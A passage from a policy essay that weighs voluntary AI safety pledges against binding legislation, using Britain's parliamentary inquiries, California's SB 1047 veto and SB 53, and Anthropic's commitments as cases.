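The opposing view is that a pledge lets politicians feel they have acted and lets a company point to its good intentions whenever someone proposes a binding rule. Critics assume that legislators would have acted sooner without the pledge, and that companies make promises partly to delay them. If companies help to write the norms, any law based on those norms may require little more than what the companies already do.

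Britain fits this account better than the EU does. It hosted the first AI summit in 2023. Almost three years later, after the attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or whether it was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists MPs' questions for the companies, including whether the law should make safety testing before release compulsory. MPs were still asking these basic questions after Britain had relied on promises for years. But the promises may not have caused the delay, since Britain might have moved just as slowly without them for fear of driving investment away.

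California's experience can support either side of the debate over voluntary norms. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. SB 53, which became law a year later with Anthropic's endorsement, mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of framework that several of them already had. A supporter of voluntary norms can argue that these frameworks made a law possible after a more ambitious bill had failed. A critic can reply that the companies' existing practice limited what the law required, so California got disclosure instead of audits.

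Recent events have weakened one premise on each side. Companies don't always use voluntary measures to prevent legislation. White notes in a letter to MPs that Amodei has proposed principles for safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, while Anthropic takes voluntary steps in the same direction. It also looks doubtful that a practice will mature undisturbed until legislators are ready. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause suggests that a burdensome norm may not survive long enough to become law.

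The two views are easier to reconcile for practices that are easy to follow than for burdensome ones. Developers can report the number of questions, the settings and a confidence interval with little effort, so companies can adopt these norms early and legislators can later write them into law with few objections. Competition gradually weakens more burdensome norms, such as delaying a release after a bad result or letting an auditor publish embarrassing evidence. Waiting for companies to agree on these norms first mostly lets the least willing company block them.
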